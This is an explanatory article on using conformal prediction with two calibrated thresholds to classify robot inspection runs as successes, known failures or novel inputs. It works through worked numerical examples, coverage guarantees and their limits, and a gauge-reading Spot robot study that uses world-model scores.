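# Conformal prediction for sorting inputs into success, known failure and novel

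## Conformal prediction and the three-way problem

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a known error rate to the output of a predictive model. A scoring model gives each input a score for how strange it looks, and the method compares a new input's score with those of past examples not used in training. Statisticians mostly use it to put a margin of error around a forecast, or to return a set of plausible labels instead of a single guess. People who monitor machines use it more narrowly, to set the score above which an input no longer counts as normal.

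*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor on a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot that reads pressure gauges with a camera that can pan, tilt and zoom. Sometimes the camera centres the dial and the robot reports the correct pressure. Sometimes a pipe hides part of the needle, or the camera views the dial from too steep an angle, and the robot reports a wrong pressure. Sometimes glare unlike any in the training videos washes out the glass, and the robot gets no reading.

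Each case calls for a different response. In Ho and colleagues' system, the robot waits after a correct reading for the command to go on to the next gauge. After a misreading, the system records the gauge, and the robot returns to it after surveying all the others. When the picture is novel because the gauge is distant and blurry, the camera zooms in and the monitor classifies the new frames. Some mix-ups are worse than others. If the monitor passes a hidden needle as a correct reading, a wrong pressure goes into the log, and a vessel near its limit may appear safe. If the monitor mistakes glare for a hidden needle, the robot only postpones a gauge that it could have read from a second picture.

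In general terms, a *success* is a run that achieves its task. A *run* is one complete attempt, recorded over time (papers also call it a trajectory, rollout or episode). A *known failure* is a failure of a kind found in the training and calibration data. A *novel input* comes from outside the known classes, and is usually called out-of-distribution (OOD) or anomalous. Ho and colleagues treat their novel cases as not unsafe because the robot reports no number. That holds for their gauges, but novelty does not in itself make an input harmless.

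Traditional models always make a prediction, as Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) point out in *Classification with Reject Option*. If an engineer trains a standard classifier on videos of good readings and of hidden needles, it divides a probability of one between two labels, "success" and "known failure". A video with glare therefore has to get one of those labels.

The usual fix is a reject option, which dates back to work by C. K. Chow in 1957. The classifier abstains when its larger probability falls below some limit. This suits a picture of a needle half hidden by a pipe, because the picture lies between the classes. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call this ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, where an input falls in a region with little or no training data. A limit on the probability can miss novelty entirely. The classifier has learned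 a boundary between two groups of pictures, and a glare picture may be far from both groups but also far from the boundary. The classifier could then assign a probability of 0.99 to a label that has nothing to do with the picture.

Training on successes alone doesn't solve the problem either. Such a detector flags both the hidden needle and the glare without distinguishing between them, and Ho and colleagues object that an alarm alone gives the robot no guidance on what to do next. Adding a class for novel pictures would require examples of them, and any collection would miss those that had not yet appeared. The remaining option is to test each known class separately, asking whether the picture is strange for a success and whether it is strange for a known failure. The two answers allow four combinations, and a picture that is strange for both classes is the natural candidate for novel. Each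 test needs a cut-off, which conformal prediction can set.

### Setting the threshold

*Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) gave each prediction a confidence and a "possibility", which was small when neither of two labels suited the data. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) dates split conformal prediction, now the most widely used version, to work by Vovk, Harris Papadopoulos and Kostas Proedrou in 2002.

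The engineer divides the examples of a class, say successful gauge readings, into two parts and proceeds as follows.

1. Use the first part to train a model that gives any input a *nonconformity score*, a number that says how unlike the reference group the input is. Higher means stranger.
2. Run the model on the second part, the *calibration set*, and write down the n scores.
3. Choose an *error level* α, the share of genuine successes that the monitor may reject. Sort the calibration scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the *threshold*. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
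4. Accept a new input as a success if its score is at or below the threshold, and otherwise reject it.

The score can come from almost anything. In robotics it often comes from a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the next observation. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares several such scores. One is the gap between the predicted state and the actual next state. Another measures the model's uncertainty. The model outputs a bell curve for each element of a compressed future image, and the score is the average standard deviation of these curves. If the model has trained only on successes, both scores should rise when a run departs from a normal success.

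Now a case small enough to do by hand. Suppose 19 successful readings are left for calibration and the model gives them these scores (invented, and already sorted):

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 4.0, 4.7, 6.2

With α = 0.10 the rank is ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18, so the threshold is the 18th score, 4.7. A new picture with a score of 3.0 passes as a success, but a picture with a score of 5.1 does not, even though one of the calibration successes scored higher. By setting the error level above zero, the engineer agrees in advance to turn away a few genuine successes that look odd.

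The n + 1 in the formula matters for small sets. Say the engineer adds one more run and has 20 scores. The plain 90% quantile is the 18th score, and a new success falls at or below it with probability 18/21, about 86%. The corrected rank is ⌈21 × 0.90⌉ = 19, which gives 19/21, a little over 90%. With 1,000 scores the plain quantile gives 900/1001, or 89.9%, so the correction makes little difference. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, uses the uncorrected quantile and therefore treats its error level as approximate.

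The formula also implies a minimum number of calibration runs. When α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), the rank exceeds n, so no score has that rank. The threshold is then infinite, and the monitor accepts everything. An error level of 0.10 needs at least 9 calibration runs, 0.05 needs 19, and 0.01 needs 99.

### Why the guarantee holds

*Coverage* is the probability that the monitor accepts a new member of the class. Coverage is at least 1 − α, and the proof is short.

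Adding the score of a new success to the 19 calibration scores gives 20 scores, which we assume for now are all different. If the 20 runs were equally likely to have come in any order, the new score has probability 1/20 of taking each rank from 1 (smallest) to 20 (largest). At rank 18, the new score has 17 calibration scores below it, so it is below the threshold, which is the 18th smallest calibration score, and passes. At rank 19, it has 18 calibration scores below it, including the threshold, and fails. The new success therefore passes at ranks 1 to 18, with probability 18/20 = 0.90.

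For any n and α, with s₍ₖ₎ for the k-th smallest calibration score, the same count gives

P(s_new ≤ s₍ₖ₎) = k/(n + 1) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques F., 2023) gives the middle term as the exact probability. Rounding up adds less than one rank, so coverage also stays below 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) and the rule isn't excessively cautious. Ties can push coverage above this upper limit but not below 1 − α, because a score equal to the threshold passes.

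The argument uses only the order of the scores, not their size, but it does depend on keeping the calibration examples out of training. Barber explains in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty Without Distributional Assumptions Via Conformal Prediction* that once training has fixed the scoring model, the held-out examples and the new one are still interchangeable. If the engineer had calibrated on the training videos, which the model had already fitted, their scores would probably be too low. The threshold would then be too low as well, and new successes would exceed it more often than α allows.

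The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new runs, so the threshold from one particular set of 19 may do noticeably better or worse.

### The same rule as a p-value

Statisticians often write the rule in another form. The *conformal p-value* of a new input is

p = (1 + the number of calibration scores at or above the new score)/(n + 1),

which is the share of all n + 1 scores, the new one included, that are at least as strange as the new one. The monitor accepts the input when p is greater than α.

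Of the 19 scores above, six are at least 3.0, so a picture scoring 3.0 has p = 7/20 = 0.35 and passes. Only one is above 5.1, so a picture scoring 5.1 has p = 2/20 = 0.10. This is not greater than α, so the picture fails, as it did against the threshold. A picture stranger than all 19 has p = 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest value possible with 19 examples. If there are no ties, p for a genuine success is equally likely to be 1/20, 2/20 and so on up to 1, by the same rank argument.

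Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) show in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* that the p-value and the threshold accept the same labels (their scores run the other way, so a high score means typical). They also note that the p-value takes more computing, because every new input must be compared with the calibration scores. But the p-value is graded, so the engineer can see that one picture passed easily while another barely passed. A p-value of 0.35 means that roughly 35% of successes look at least this strange, not that the reading has a 35% chance of being correct. A hidden needle can also get 0.35 if the score is poor at detecting hidden needles.

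In *class-conditional calibration*, the engineer calibrates each class on its own examples, so every input has one p-value per class. The labels whose p-values exceed α form the input's *prediction set*, which may hold one label, several or none. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call the largest p-value credibility. Low credibility means that no known label fits well. Gammerman and colleagues had earlier used "possibility" for much the same purpose.

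### What "distribution-free" promises

The literature describes conformal prediction as *distribution-free*, which Barber defines to mean that the guarantee holds for every distribution the data could have. By contrast, if an engineer sets the alarm at three standard deviations above the mean score, the share of successes that trigger it depends on the shape of their score distribution. The share is about one in 740 for a bell curve, but can be as high as one in ten for other shapes. The engineer could test for the shape first, but Barber objects that such tests often rest on further assumptions. The rank argument needs no such test because it doesn't depend on the shape.

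The coverage guarantee also holds for any score, including a useless one. If the scoring model is broken and gives each picture a random number, the 19 random numbers still have an 18th smallest, and a new success still has a 90% chance of falling at or below it. A picture with a hidden needle or glare has the same chance. Coverage is exactly what the theorem guarantees, but the monitor catches only one failure in ten. Angelopoulos and Bates make the same point about random scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls the choice of score "the single most important decision" in applying the method.

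Conformal prediction limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee a detection rate. In an example with text, Angelopoulos and Bates calibrated a ready-made model that rates the toxicity of online comments, using harmless comments and α = 0.10. The theorem therefore limits mistaken flags to 10% of harmless comments. The resulting threshold caught 70% of the toxic comments in a dataset from Wikipedia's talk pages, but this result is specific to that model and dataset. A better or worse model could have caught 95% or 15% under the same guarantee.

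### Exchangeability

Conformal prediction does assume *exchangeability*, which means that the calibration examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. This is slightly weaker than the usual assumption that data are independent and identically distributed. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, but so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent.

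For the gauges, suppose the scores of the 19 calibration visits and the new visit are shuffled together. The exchangeability assumption fails if someone who knows how the robot collected the data can pick out the new score more often than one time in 20. Visits that the engineer picks at random from the same rounds of the same plant should pass this check. They may well fail it if the calibration visits were in summer and the new visit is in winter, when the light is different.

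A series of measurements in which each depends on the last is not exchangeable either, even if it has no trend. Barber gives this as the standard counter-example. Video frames form such a series, because glare in one frame usually means glare in the next. A hundred frames from a single visit therefore count as far fewer than a hundred calibration examples. Ho and colleagues score each run by its largest frame score, so each run contributes one number and only the runs need to be exchangeable.

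A novel input is, almost by definition, not exchangeable with the calibration successes, so the theorem gives no probability that the monitor will reject it. A good scoring model will probably give glare a high score, but we need to test on actual glare to measure how often it does.

### False alarms and missed failures

A *false alarm* is a successful run that the monitor flags as a failure or as novel. For example, the robot correctly reads a dial in plain view, but a passing shadow raises the score to 5.1, so the robot spends time on a second look. A *missed failure* is a failed run that the monitor labels a success. For example, a pipe covers the tip of the needle and the robot reports 4 bar when the vessel is at 9, but the score is 3.9, so the monitor accepts the reading.

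Papers more often use the terms "false positive" and "false negative", which can mislead because "positive" may mean either an alarm or a pass. Ho and colleagues write in one place that minimizing false positives is the more critical aim for safe deployment, and in another that false positives are preferable to false negatives in safety-critical domains. Most likely, they use "positive" in different senses in the two passages.

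A threshold set from successful runs bounds only the false alarms. At α = 0.10, the monitor rejects, on average, at most 10 of every 100 correct readings. It misses fewer failures when their scores lie further above those of successes, and more when the limit on false alarms is stricter. At α = 0.05, the rank for the 19 scores becomes 19 and the threshold rises from 4.7 to 6.2, so a hidden needle with a score of 5.5, which the monitor would have caught at α = 0.10, passes as a correct reading. To bound missed failures in the same way, an engineer has to calibrate on failures.

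## What two calibrated thresholds guarantee

An engineer who has recordings of known failures can calibrate on them just as on successes. One model, trained on successful gauge readings, gives each picture a success score, which is high when the picture is strange for a success. A second model, trained on known failures, gives a failure score, which is high when the picture is strange for a known failure. The engineer uses held-out successes to set a *success threshold* at error level α_S, and held-out known failures to set a *failure threshold* at error level α_F. Comparing each picture's two scores with their thresholds gives four possible outcomes.

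| Success threshold | Failure threshold | Prediction set | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | fails | {success} | success |
| fails | passes | {known failure} | known failure |
| fails | fails | empty | novel |
| passes | passes | {success, known failure} | ambiguous |

Suppose the success threshold is still 4.7 and the failure threshold is 3.5. A dial in plain view has a success score of 2.0 and a failure score of 6.8, so it is labeled a success. A hidden needle scores 5.5 and 1.9, so it is a known failure. Glare scores 8.1 and 7.4, so it fails both tests and counts as novel. A picture in which a pipe just touches the tip of the needle might score 4.1 and 3.2 and pass both tests. The engineer compares each score only with its own threshold, because the two scores come from different models and may be on different scales.

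The third column is the class-conditional prediction set introduced earlier, with "success" and "known failure" as its two labels. "Novel" means the set is empty, so it needs no examples of its own. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues build a classifier with a reject option in the same way. It outputs a label only when the set contains exactly one. They treat an empty set as novelty rejection and a two-label set as ambiguity rejection. Ho and colleagues define the first three outcomes for their gauge robot but do not label the fourth.

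### What each error level bounds

Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, use the term class-specific coverage for a separate requirement on each class. Here it amounts to two inequalities:

P(fails the success threshold, given a success) ≤ α_S

P(fails the failure threshold, given a known failure) ≤ α_F

A success that does not meet the success threshold is labeled either "known failure" or "novel", and both labels are false alarms. The false-alarm rate is therefore at most α_S.

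The monitor labels a known failure "success" only if it passes the success threshold and fails the failure threshold. A known failure fails the failure threshold with probability at most α_F, so the monitor labels at most a share α_F of known failures as successes. This bound holds even if the success model is poor. If every hidden needle passed the success threshold, most would still pass the failure threshold too, and the monitor would label them ambiguous.

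Ambiguous pictures don't count as errors under either bound, because an ambiguous success or known failure has passed the threshold of its own class. Both guarantees therefore hold even if both models give random scores, like the broken model described earlier. With α_S = α_F = 0.10, about 81% of pictures (0.9 × 0.9) would then be labelled ambiguous, 9% successes, 9% known failures and 1% novel.

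If the robot logs ambiguous pictures as correct, the broken monitor misses 90% of known failures. If the robot raises an alarm for them, 91% of successes trigger one.

The error levels also don't determine which mistake the monitor makes. With α_F = 0.10, up to 10 of every 100 known failures don't pass the failure threshold. All ten might pass the success threshold and put wrong pressures in the log, or all ten might fail it and be labelled "novel", which at least prompts a second look. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) makes this point for any two-class conformal rule. Calibration controls the total error for each class, but how that error splits between the two kinds of mistake depends on the data the rule is used on.

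Zwart's remedy is to freeze the thresholds and count the four outcomes for each class on a separate labelled set. The calibration examples are unsuitable for this count because the thresholds were chosen using them.

A single threshold for both classes would need fewer examples, but it could meet its overall target despite a high error rate in the rarer class. In an example by Sadinle and colleagues, 95% of cases belong to class 1. The measurements follow two bell curves, centred at −1 for class 1 and +1 for class 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A rule that always returns the more likely label is right 96% of the time overall, which meets a 95% target, but only 32% of the time for class 2. In an inspection, known failures are usually the rarer class. Separate thresholds avoid this problem, and their bounds hold whatever the mix of successes and failures, as long as each class still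 looks as it did during calibration.

### No bound for novel inputs

The two inequalities apply only to successes and known failures, so they do not limit how often the monitor mislabels novel inputs. Suppose a gauge jams at 4 bar while the pressure in the vessel rises to 9 bar. The data contain no jammed gauges, so this input is novel, and the robot reports the wrong pressure. But the picture looks exactly like one of a working gauge at 4 bar. If pictures of working gauges at 4 bar pass the success threshold and fail the failure threshold, so do all pictures of this jammed gauge, and the monitor labels every one of these novel inputs a success.

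Suppose that the only novel pictures in another plant have severe glare, and all of them fail both thresholds. That monitor catches 100% of its novel inputs, yet both plants could have used the same models, calibration pictures and thresholds. The acceptance rate for novel inputs can therefore be anything from 0 to 100%, and neither a lower error level nor more calibration data guarantees a limit on it. A better score will help with glare, but no score computed from the picture alone can detect the jammed needle. Some methods do provide guarantees for novel inputs, but only by adding assumptions about those inputs.

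### Empty sets without novel inputs

Conversely, a picture can be labeled "novel" without being novel. For example, a success with an odd shadow may fail both the success and the known-failure thresholds, which leaves its prediction set empty. The two inequalities limit such errors to at most a share α_S of successes and a share α_F of known failures.

Sadinle and colleagues attribute empty sets to anomalies, large error levels, and classes that lie far apart. They illustrate the effect of the error level with three bell-shaped classes and no anomalies. At an error level of 0.20 for every class, one region of the space gets no label. At 0.10, this region shrinks and a region with more than one label appears. At 0.05, the empty region is gone and the ambiguous region has grown.

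If every case belongs to some known class, an empty set is a defect. One remedy is to give those cases an ordinary classifier's answer, and another is to loosen the thresholds until every case has a label. Either remedy would remove an inspection robot's only sign that an input is novel.

The choice of score can also change what an empty set means. If an engineer replaces the two separate models with one ordinary classifier and scores each label as one minus its probability, the two scores always add up to 1. Zwart shows that such a monitor can produce empty sets or two-label sets, but never both kinds. If the two thresholds add up to more than 1, no picture can fail both, so the monitor can never call a picture novel.

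If the two thresholds add up to less than 1, empty sets are possible, but they signal ambiguity rather than novelty. With a success threshold of 0.3 and a failure threshold of 0.4, a picture gets an empty set when the classifier's probability of success is between 0.4 and 0.7. Such pictures are near the boundary between the classes, like one of a half-hidden needle. Glare can still get a 0.99 probability of success and pass. For an empty set to mean "unlike anything known", a picture must be able to score high on both measures at once, which is possible with separate models for the two classes.

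### The error rate among single labels

An operator who sees the label "success" or "known failure" wants to know how often such a label is wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues answer this for ordinary conformal prediction, with one error level α for both classes and no novel inputs. Conformal prediction counts an error whenever the true label is missing from the set. An empty set is then always an error, and a two-label set never is. All other errors are wrong single labels, so

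α = P(empty) + P(wrong, given a single label) × P(single).

Rearranging gives the error rate among single labels:

P(wrong, given a single label) = (α − P(empty))/P(single).

The equation holds exactly when the method breaks ties at random and receives the true label after each prediction. With split conformal prediction, the total error rate averaged over calibration sets is at most α. For a single fixed calibration set, this bound needs a correction, given below.

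Suppose α = 0.10, and 4% of sets are empty, 80% hold one label and 16% hold two. The error rate among single-label sets is (0.10 − 0.04)/0.80 = 7.5%. If no sets were empty and only half held one label, the rate would be 0.10/0.50 = 20%, twice the chosen error level, because two-label sets contain no errors by definition and all the errors would fall on the single-label sets.

A milder version of this appears in Zwart's data on chemical toxicity. In one test, 76.8% of the compounds got a single label and 23.2% got both, so no set was empty. The single label was wrong for 8.1% of all compounds, or 10.5% of those that got a single label.

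An engineer can use the formula to estimate the rate without knowing any true labels. If n new inputs produce e empty sets and s single-label sets, the estimate is (nα − e)/s. With α = 0.1, 1,000 inputs, 40 empty sets and 800 single-label sets, the estimate is (100 − 40)/800, again 7.5%.

However, novel inputs can make the estimate too low. If we add 60 glare pictures to these 1,000 inputs and the monitor correctly returns an empty set for each, 60 of the 800 single labels are still wrong, so the true rate is still 7.5%. But the estimate falls to (106 − 100)/800, or 0.75%. The formula subtracts every empty set from the expected number of errors, so each novel picture that the monitor catches makes the single labels look more reliable than they are.

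The formula also averages over the two classes. A version for known failures alone needs the share of known failures that get an empty set, which nobody can observe in use because the true class of a picture with an empty set is unknown. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues mention the cautious option of setting that share to zero and accepting a higher limit, and also suggest estimating it from labelled training data.

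Predictions with a single label may also be rare. On a dataset about the biodegradability of chemicals, a simple nearest-neighbour method gave a single label in at most about 40% of its predictions, whatever the error level. A monitor like that would leave at least about 60% of its cases for someone else to decide.

### How much one calibration set can differ from the average

These bounds hold on average over possible calibration sets, but a robot uses one set, perhaps for years. If that set's scores happen to be low, the threshold will be too low, and the excess false alarms will recur on every round.

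How large this effect can be depends only on the number of calibration examples and the rank. Imagine all possible successes lined up by score. Each calibration success is equally likely to fall anywhere along the line, whatever the shape of the score distribution. The threshold is the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores, and its coverage is the share of the line at or below it. If the scores are independent and have no ties, this share follows a *Beta distribution*, a standard distribution for random proportions:

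coverage ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k), with mean k/(n + 1).

Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) derive this law in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* and warn that small calibration sets often give coverage well below the promised level. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that how often an engineer draws a set with such low coverage depends on the lower tail of the distribution.

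Ho and colleagues' calibration sets contain 45 successes and 37 known failures. With α = 0.10, the corrected rank formula gives ⌈46 × 0.90⌉ = 42 for the successes and ⌈38 × 0.90⌉ = 35 for the known failures.

| | 45 successes | 37 known failures |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of coverage | Beta(42, 4) | Beta(35, 3) |
| Mean coverage | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| Middle 90% of calibration sets | 84% to 97% | 84% to 98% |
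| Chance of coverage below 90% | 33% | 27% |

The mean coverages exceed 90% because the formula rounds the rank up. Even so, a set of 45 successes has about a 33% chance of giving a coverage below 90%. This is the binomial probability that at most three of the 45 calibration scores come from the strangest 10% of successes. The two calibration sets are independent, so the chance that at least one of the two thresholds has a coverage below 90% is about 51%.

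Halving the spread takes roughly four times as many examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a variance of α(1 − α)/(n + 2) for n examples, so at α = 0.10 the standard deviation is about 3 percentage points with 100 examples and 1 point with 1,000.

*Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) points out that a test on new data adds its own noise. With 45 calibration successes and 45 test successes, the measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so measured coverage of 85% would be weak evidence that anything had gone wrong.

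In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) raise the variation in error rate between calibration datasets as an objection to conformal prediction for robots. In a toy problem, they calibrated many failure predictors, each on its own dataset, for an error rate of at most 5%. The average error rate met the target, but many of the predictors exceeded 5%.

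Their alternative comes from PAC-Bayes theory, a branch of learning theory whose bounds hold for most training sets, not just on average. It can limit both false alarms and missed failures, but it needs a lot of data. For a drone that avoids obstacles, they used 20,000 simulated environments and obtained an upper bound of 12.8% on the total error rate; the measured rate was 10.1%.

### Correcting for a fixed calibration set

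Conformal prediction can also give a bound that holds for most calibration sets, if the engineer picks a stricter threshold. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues do this by lowering the error level before calibration. For n calibration examples and an accepted chance δ of drawing a bad set, the lowered level is

α̃ = α − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

A monitor with its threshold set at α̃ has a true error rate of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Splitting the errors as before shows that, with the same probability, the error rate among its single labels is at most (α − P(empty))/P(single), where P(empty) and P(single) refer to the monitor with the stricter threshold. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues print α̃ instead of α in this formula, which is a stronger claim than their premise supports.

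With α = δ = 0.10, the lowered level is 0.052 for 500 examples and negative for 115 or fewer. The threshold is finite only with at least 135 examples, so a set of 45 is far too small for this correction.

The formula for α̃ relies on a general inequality that is looser than necessary. Zwart works directly from the Beta distribution and chooses the lowest rank for which coverage reaches 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ. At α = δ = 0.10, this method needs only 22 examples. For 45 successes, the rank rises from 42 under the ordinary rule to 44. For 37 known failures, it rises from 35 to 37, which is the rank of the highest score in the set. In Zwart's simulations with 100 calibration examples, coverage over the next 100 inputs fell below 90% in 41% of trials under the ordinary rule and in 9.6% under the corrected one.

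The drawback of higher thresholds is more ambiguity, because more pictures pass both tests. Across twelve toxicity tests, the average number of labels per compound rose from 1.41 to 1.54.

### How many examples each class needs

With the minimum calibration set sizes given by the rank formula, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single outlier or mislabelled example can set it. The Beta distribution shows how unreliable such a threshold is.

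| Error level | Smallest calibration set | Mean coverage | One set in 20 gives coverage below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 90% | 72% |
| 5% | 19 | 95% | 85% |
| 1% | 99 | 99% | 97% |

These minimums apply to each threshold separately, which matters if the engineer wants to distinguish kinds of failure. Ho and colleagues' known failures include gauges outside the picture, hidden needles and dials seen from too wide an angle. A single failure threshold bounds only the average error rate across these kinds. If one known failure in ten is a wide-angle view, the monitor could label every wide-angle view a success and still meet α_F = 0.10.

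Setting a separate threshold for each kind of failure closes this gap but divides the data. If 37 failures are split evenly among three kinds, each kind has 12 or 13. That is enough for an error level of 10% but not for 5%, which all 37 together would allow. An error level of 1% requires at least 99 recorded failures of each kind, or 297 in total, and a well-run plant may take years to record that many. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues describe the same difficulty in aircraft design, where engineers want a separate error margin for each region of the aircraft, but even a large dataset has few points in some regions.

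With several failure thresholds, a picture counts as a success only if it passes the success threshold and fails every failure threshold. A genuine success might pass any failure threshold we add, which would make it ambiguous. A novel picture could also pass the added threshold and be mistaken for something known.

### A round of 1,000 readings

Suppose the robot takes 1,000 readings, of which 940 are successes, 50 are known failures and 10 are novel. Both error levels are 0.10. On average, the success threshold rejects at most 94 successes and the failure threshold rejects at most 5 known failures. The table uses both maximums and assumes that no reading is ambiguous. The split of the 94 and the 5 between the wrong labels is invented, and so is the whole row for novel readings, since no theorem restricts it.

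| True state | Labelled success | Labelled known failure | Labelled novel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 846 | 30 | 64 | 940 |
| Known failure | 2 | 45 | 3 | 50 |
| Novel | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 849 | 76 | 75 | 1,000 |

The robot raises 151 alarms, and 94 of them are false. The whole round contains only 60 real problems, so false alarms would outnumber correct ones even if the monitor caught every problem. The label "novel" is the least reliable, because only 8 of the 75 readings with that label are novel. The label "success" is much more reliable, with 3 errors in 849 readings. Even if all 5 known failures that fail their threshold and all 10 novel readings were labeled "success", the errors would be 15 in 861, or 1.7%.

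This is consistent with the guarantee, which limits the share of successes that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. The second share also depends on how rare real problems are.

The size of the calibration set also matters here. With 45 calibration successes and the ordinary rank of 42, the expected number of false alarms per round, averaged over calibration sets, is 82. For the middle 90% of sets, the average per round is between about 29 and 154. An engineer with an unlucky set will see about 150 false alarms per round until someone recalibrates the monitor.

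Lowering α_S to 0.01 cuts the limit on false alarms from 94 to about 9, but requires at least 99 calibration successes. The limit of 5 missed known failures stays the same because it depends only on the failure threshold. But the success threshold rises, so more hidden needles pass both tests and become ambiguous. Some glare pictures that used to fail both tests may also now pass as successes.

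## A gauge-reading robot with a success model and a failure model

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Robotics and Automation, Ho and colleagues used this pair of thresholds on a real robot. They know of no earlier robotics system that uses conformal prediction both to classify kinds of failure and to reject novel inputs.

An operator controls the robot remotely. Its body stays still while the camera turns, tilts and zooms towards a gauge, and the monitor scores the video. Because the monitor doesn't receive the operator's commands, it works with any way of steering the camera, but it can't use scores that depend on the robot's actions.

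A run is a success if the robot reports a correct reading, a known failure if it reports a wrong one, and novel if it reports none. Some readings are wrong because the camera can't turn far enough to centre the dial.

Ho and colleagues call the conditions that prevent a reading "non-safety-critical". This is true by definition, since a run in which glare led to a wrong number would be a failure. But the monitor uses only the video, so a "novel" label doesn't guarantee that the robot reported nothing. The novel test videos show conditions such as shadows, glare and blur, so the results provide little evidence about other kinds of novelty, such as the jammed gauge described earlier.

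### From video to score

The system starts with NVIDIA's Cosmos tokenizer, a pretrained network that compresses video into a grid of numbers and can turn the grid back into pictures. According to *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025), it is trained to preserve as much of the visual information as possible. Ho and colleagues leave its weights unchanged, so they don't have to train a large encoder of their own. They shrink each frame from 1200 × 700 to 512 × 288 pixels, and the tokenizer reduces that to a grid of 32 × 18 positions. A much smaller world model then predicts the next frame's grid from the current one.

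They train this world model twice. The success model learns from 14 videos of successes and the failure model from 14 videos of known failures, with 6 more of each for validation. Training takes about 34 hours per model.

Consecutive frames are often almost identical, so a model could get a low error just by copying the current frame. Ho and colleagues therefore skip some frames, and they add a term to the training loss that favours predictions closer to the next frame than to the current one. Other terms compare the predicted and actual frames by their pixels, their compressed grids and how similar they would look to a person.

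They tried seven nonconformity scores. "Latent" refers to the compressed grid.

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Pixel difference between a frame and its reconstruction |
| Latent prediction error | Gap between the predicted and actual next frame, in compressed form |
| Latent standard deviation | Variation of the compressed frames over time |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the centre of a fitted bell-shaped distribution, adjusted for its spread in each direction |
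| Latent distance (L2) | Straight-line distance from the average calibration example |
| Latent cosine distance | Difference in direction, ignoring length |
| Training loss | The quantity that training minimises |

Each pair of frames in a run gets a score, and the run's score is the highest of these. A longer video is more likely to have a high maximum, so Ho and colleagues trim the videos to equal length. The videos average about 10 seconds.

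The success threshold comes from the maximum scores of 45 successes, and the failure threshold from those of 37 known failures. Both thresholds stay constant during a run.

Other recent robot monitors also use one maximum per run and a constant threshold, but they differ in which rank sets the threshold. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the plain 90% quantile of the calibration maxima. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the corrected rank and excludes error levels too low for the number of calibration runs. Ho and colleagues write only that they set thresholds "at a chosen quantile level", which suggests the plain quantile.

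### Accuracy with latent prediction error

The test set has 45 successes, 37 known failures and 53 novel runs. Ho and colleagues judged that latent prediction error gave the most reliable results. The counts below are converted from the percentages they report. The brackets give 95% Wilson confidence intervals, which are standard for proportions from small samples.

| Quantile | Successes correct | Known failures correct | Novel runs correct |
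|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 41 of 45 (79–96%) | 34 of 37 (79–97%) | 48 of 53 (80–96%) |
| 95% | 34 of 45 (61–86%) | 33 of 37 (75–96%) | 41 of 53 (64–87%) |
| 100% | 4 of 45 (4–21%) | 0 of 37 (0–9%) | 0 of 53 (0–7%) |

At the 90% quantile, accuracy is about 91% in each class, and the paper's claim of "over 90% accuracy" is based on this row. The data are also compatible with a true accuracy of 80% in any of the three classes. The intervals treat the test videos as independent, so they are too narrow if several videos show the same gauge in the same light. Choosing this row probably also makes the result look slightly better than it is, because Ho and colleagues compared seven scores at three quantiles on the test videos and then highlighted the best combination.

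For the known classes, 91% is about as high as the 90% quantile allows. A success counts as correct only if it passes the success threshold and fails the failure threshold, so accuracy on successes can't exceed the coverage of the success threshold. The same limit applies to known failures and the failure threshold. A plain 90% quantile takes roughly the 41st of 45 scores and the 34th of 37, which gives an average coverage of about 89% for each class. Even a score that separated the classes perfectly would therefore do no better on average. The 91% does imply that few successes or known failures passed both thresholds.

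Novel runs have no such ceiling. The result of 48 out of 53 depends entirely on how well the score separates these shadows, glare and blur from the known classes, and no theorem predicts it.

### Where the novel runs went

Ho and colleagues also report how many of the 53 novel runs each model rejected on its own, which lets us work out how all of them were sorted. At the 90% quantile, the success model rejected 50 runs, and the failure model rejected 48 of those 50. So 2 runs failed only the success threshold and count as known failures, and the other 3 passed both thresholds.

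| Quantile | Labelled novel | Labelled known failure | Labelled success | Passed both thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
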